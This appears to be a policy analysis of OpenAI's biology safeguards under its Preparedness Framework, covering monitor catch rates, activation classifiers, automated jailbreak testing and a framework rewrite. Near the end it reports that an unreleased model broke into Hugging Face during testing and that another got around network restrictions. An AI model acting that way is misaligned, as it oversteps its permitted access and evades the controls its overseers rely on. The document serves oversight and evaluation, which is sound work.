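OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated release that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the associated risks. For instance, a slightly improved GPT-5 wouldn't need a new report if the GPT-5 report still covered the ways someone might misuse the updated model.

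OpenAI gives four examples of releases that do fall under the framework:

- every frontier model (one of its most advanced) that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do
- an existing model offered on new terms, such as with downloadable weights, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update, or a *distilled* model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), whose abilities rise unexpectedly

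The general rule and the example of frontier models can conflict. If a successor to GPT-5 were much better at biology but clearly below Critical, the general rule might not require a review, because OpenAI already has a report on the risks of a High model. But the example would require one, because it covers every frontier model. OpenAI seems to follow the broader reading, since it evaluated even closely related coding models such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex under the framework.

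A release may need a review but no new safeguards. OpenAI expects most releases to require few additional safeguards and little additional safeguard testing.

Reusing safeguards is sensible up to a point. A monitor that reads text can check answers from many models, so when OpenAI fixes it for one model, the fix protects the others. A safeguard that has been running for months has also faced real users, who may try things that no hired tester thought of.

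But small changes can add up. Suppose a monitor catches 84% of one model's dangerous answers, and each later model writes in a way that lowers that share by two percentage points. No single release would look alarming, but after five of them the monitor would catch only 74%. OpenAI used the same reasoning about capability when it decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as High, and the reasoning applies equally to safeguards.

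As a second check, the framework requires OpenAI to verify any "reasonable evidence" that its safeguards aren't working as expected and to review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for that review and doesn't specify who carries it out. It also doesn't require OpenAI to restrict the model in the meantime or publish the result.

### The models after GPT-5

OpenAI reused its judgment of GPT-5 for GPT-5-Codex, a version with extra training for programming. It treated the new model as High in biology too, gave it the safeguards from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and referred readers to SAG's earlier recommendation to treat gpt-5-thinking as High. The extra training emphasized coding style, so there was little reason to expect new abilities in biology.

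The table shows what OpenAI reported about later models.

| Model | High in biology? | What OpenAI reported about safeguards or SAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Yes | Safeguards from GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent; a reference to SAG's recommendation on GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Safety measures "largely the same" as GPT-5's |
| GPT-5.2 | Implied | Safeguards shared across the GPT-5 family |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Safeguards shared across the GPT-5 family |
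| GPT-5.4 | Implied | Topical classifiers, according to a later card |
| GPT-5.5 | Implied | Topical classifiers; targeted red teaming of biology capabilities before release |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | A new kind of classifier for two of the models; an outside test of refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | New safeguard tests; a recommendation from SAG; a decision by leadership that the safeguards suffice |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Yes | The safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna; new jailbreak tests |

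SAG may have taken part even where a row doesn't mention it. "Implied" marks an inference from a later card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company was treating the model as High in biology "like other recent models", which suggests that it had treated GPT-5.2, which came shortly before, the same way. The GPT-6 Astra card mentions topical classifiers from "GPT-5.5 and prior releases", which suggests that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had them too.

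The High label has lasted for more than a year. OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing" to treat GPT-5.1 as High, and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) refers readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the protections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions targeted red teaming, so there was at least some new work on biology by April 2026. The clearest new judgment came with GPT-6 Astra in September.

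Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released two smaller models, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, its fastest model. It gave them the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 counterparts instead of Astra's. In October, it published an addendum to the Astra card for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra.

Models treated as High in biology now vary widely in ability. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and Astra 57.8%. On its test about human pathogens, GPT-5 scored 53.7% and Astra 65.9%. The comparison is approximate because Astra's figures exclude questions it refused, but GPT-5 seldom refused any. Safeguards that were good enough for GPT-5 might not be good enough for Astra, even though both are High, because a single dangerous answer from Astra may be more accurate and complete.

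### A new judgment for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the most informative record of the process since GPT-5. OpenAI states that the internal Safeguards Report informed SAG's "recommendation" and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for the public launch. The biology sections of the 2025 cards do not mention a decision by leadership.

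Readers still don't know in any detail what SAG recommended, or whether it set conditions. The statement also covers biology and cybersecurity together, and Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity may well have taken up most of SAG's attention.

OpenAI again called the High label in biology precautionary. It ran four automated tests of the knowledge a novice would need. The table compares Astra's scores with the indicative thresholds. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, it also calculates an upper bound that counts every refusal as correct.

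| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds by the upper bound but only two by its actual score. OpenAI is considering dropping two of the tests because it thinks they may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too well to be told apart. It also says that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". So more than a year after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI still hasn't established whether its models meet its own definition of High.

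The line between High and Critical matters more now, because OpenAI couldn't reuse the existing safeguards for a model that reached Critical in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses to check for Critical. It came closest on a test about viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells), scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Three of the tests are new, and OpenAI says setting their thresholds was difficult. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

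OpenAI's threat model has grown since 2025, but its main assumption is still that attackers will question the model persistently. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help with several steps. Calling this a hypothesis is more candid than the flat assertion in the 2025 cards. OpenAI now tests its safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and has shown the scenarios to selected outsiders.

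It is less clear how OpenAI now treats the risk from experts. In 2025, it worried about novices making known threats and experts making or modifying them. In the Astra card, it associates High with a novice pursuing a known pathogen and Critical with an expert pursuing a new one. An expert who wants to modify a known pathogen fits neither description very well, though one of the unpublished scenarios may cover this.

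The card's safeguards section also has no passages like those in the 2025 cards on why the remaining risk was small and which weaknesses OpenAI had accepted.

### What later tests revealed about earlier models

When OpenAI tests a new model, it often tests older ones for comparison, and the older models' results are some of the best public evidence about models people were already using.

One comparison covers how often each model handled biology requests properly without help from the monitors.

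| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe responses | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual use: safe responses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor on both kinds of dangerous request, although it was much less likely to turn away legitimate users. The drops could be due to chance. Still, a newer model isn't automatically safer, and a company that only reprinted old results wouldn't notice if a new model were less safe.

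The same models refused far less often when tested on jailbreaks. OpenAI had AI systems write these prompts to target its models, and again ran the test without the monitors.

| Model | High-risk biology: refusals | Severe biology: refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

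OpenAI built the test from attacks meant to defeat its earlier models, so the low scores look worse than they are and don't measure how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved with ordinary users or even ordinary attackers. The scores do show that a capable automated attacker could find many prompts that the model's training didn't stop, which left the monitors to do most of the blocking.

A rough calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. In 2025, the two monitors together would have caught about 80.4% of unsafe answers if their failures were independent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 89.7% of the severe attacks. With monitors of that quality, the share that got through would be:

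89.7% × (1 − 0.804) ≈ 17.6%

For Astra, which failed to refuse 1.8%, the result would be about 0.4%. These figures show why OpenAI's work on the model itself was worthwhile, but they aren't estimates of real failure rates, because OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring for GPT-5.6 Sol and a model can fail to refuse without giving a useful answer. FAR.AI had warned before the release of ChatGPT Agent that the protections relied too heavily on monitoring, and Astra's training partly corrects that.

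Astra's high score also warrants some caution because OpenAI trained it to resist attacks of this general kind, and known attackers wrote half of the test prompts. The other half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which makes the result more convincing. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who changed their approach over several messages.

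SecureBio tested the product with its safeguards in place, using some requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused, and Astra refused 82.9%. But Astra answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The protected version of Astra let through about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI's policy may permit some of these requests, and SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers varied in risk. The result is hard to compare with the near-perfect figures from OpenAI's own tests, which is a good reason to have an outsider choose the questions.

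### Repairs, monitors and jailbreak hunting

OpenAI has also changed the monitors since 2025. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, it introduced *activation classifiers*, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity that suggest it is about to write something harmful. If a classifier finds one, OpenAI stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. This system, which OpenAI uses for higher-risk cases, addresses a weakness from 2025, when a user might read the start of a harmful answer before the monitor had finished checking it.

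Activation classifiers are also harder to reuse than text monitors. Internal patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each model. A text monitor can move to a new model with no further work, which makes it tempting to skip the test.

For Astra, OpenAI tested the monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of real, borderline and artificial conversations, and measured how the two tiers performed together. This joint measurement is an improvement on the 2025 cards, which gave separate figures for each tier, so readers couldn't tell how often both would fail on the same answer. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5.

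The company also searched for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity. It retried attacks that had worked in the past, varied them, and had AI systems look for new ones. One measured part of this work used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip. OpenAI found no material return of old jailbreaks. The new ones it describes concerned cyberattacks, and it does not say how many, if any, it found in biology.

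OpenAI's stated aim is more modest than the robustness claim in the 2025 cards. The company accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type and tries to ensure that finding one takes "considerable time and effort", but it hasn't said how much is enough.

Four private organizations also tried to jailbreak Astra and were told which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI explains those criteria mainly for cybersecurity, where testers have to show that a jailbroken model can still complete hacking tasks, so this result is less informative about biology.

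There is much less evidence from real use. In its framework, OpenAI suggests judging safeguards by the results of jailbreak bounties, the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments and the time taken to fix them. OpenAI gives none of these figures for biology in its account of Astra's safeguards, although it ran a bounty as part of the protections for ChatGPT Agent. These figures would be more useful than another test before launch, because they would show whether OpenAI had found and fixed jailbreaks after release, as it promised.

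The most worrying evidence from real use is still the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 reporting that some users received step-by-step guides to poisons or biological weapons. If any of the guides crossed the line OpenAI had drawn for biology, that would seem to trigger the review its framework requires when safeguards fail. OpenAI may have carried out such a review without announcing it.

In September, OpenAI described a wider range of responses to suspicious accounts. Besides suspending or banning an account, it can monitor the user more closely, apply stricter limits on answers, restrict access to advanced biology or suggest that the user apply for trusted access. Astra can also respond more cautiously to a broader set of dual-use questions from users who may be high-risk. The milder measures do less harm to a legitimate biologist flagged by mistake, so OpenAI can act earlier.

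### Trusted access for life scientists

By September 2026, OpenAI was running Trusted Access for Biology Research, a program for vetted biologists that appears to succeed the one it was still building in 2025.

The program is for organizations doing work such as developing treatments and diagnostic tests or preparing for public health emergencies. OpenAI checks each institution and its intended use, then allows its main models to give that institution some higher-risk dual-use answers. OpenAI keeps monitoring these customers and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

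Checking institutions makes sense in biology because a university or company usually has biosafety staff and can be held responsible for what happens in its laboratories. It works less well for independent researchers or small groups without much paperwork. OpenAI's equivalent program for cybersecurity accepts applications from both individuals and organizations.

In the Astra card, OpenAI doesn't say how many organizations have joined, how many it has rejected or whether anyone has misused the access. The card therefore gives no evidence on how well the vetting has worked.

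### The preparedness team after July 2026

OpenAI has reorganized the people who produce SAG's evidence, though it disputes the Financial Times's report that it disbanded the preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

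An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin acknowledged that she should have sought comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work was divided by subject.

Specialists may do better work on biology if they sit with other people who know the subject. But someone also has to notice when a weakness in one area affects another, for example when a hacking technique gets around the biology monitors. Under the 2025 framework, SAG oversees the policy together with the head of the safety organization, so that task probably now falls to SAG and Jain. SAG's members are company leaders who presumably have other jobs, so they may not have time to do what a dedicated team did.

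There is no public evidence that the change weakened the biological review of Astra. OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after the change and reported more safeguard tests for it than for GPT-5.

### A rewrite without a published result

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One reason was Astra's cybersecurity abilities. Another, Constantin reported, was that during testing a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI hadn't been running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

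OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company planned to monitor models more closely throughout development and add protections earlier. None of this was specific to biology, but a framework built around release also fits biology less well if a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

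In the meantime, OpenAI kept applying the old standard. In *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under the Preparedness Framework. The post was about cybersecurity and didn't mention SAG. SAG's recommendation appeared two days later in the system card, which still used the 2025 definitions of High and Critical in biology.

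OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new framework since then. Its *Safety* news page listed new system cards and updated rules for how models should behave among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, but no new framework. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 isn't a replacement, because OpenAI says in it that it will keep developing the older document.

The 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk* is the best indication of how the rules are changing. OpenAI now uses *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At each stage, it judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and reach. In biology, a published safety case could supply the argument about remaining risk missing from the Astra card.

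Most of the post is about models that act against their developers' wishes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions in September. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are good evidence that the company will accept delays for safety. But OpenAI attributes them to "we", so it's unclear whether SAG asked for the delays or only heard about them.

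Under the November post's looser wording, determinations only "may be reviewed" with SAG. If the new framework adopted that wording, OpenAI could release a future model without the kind of finding SAG made for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. SAG advises leadership on changes to the framework, so it should at least have a chance to object to a smaller role.
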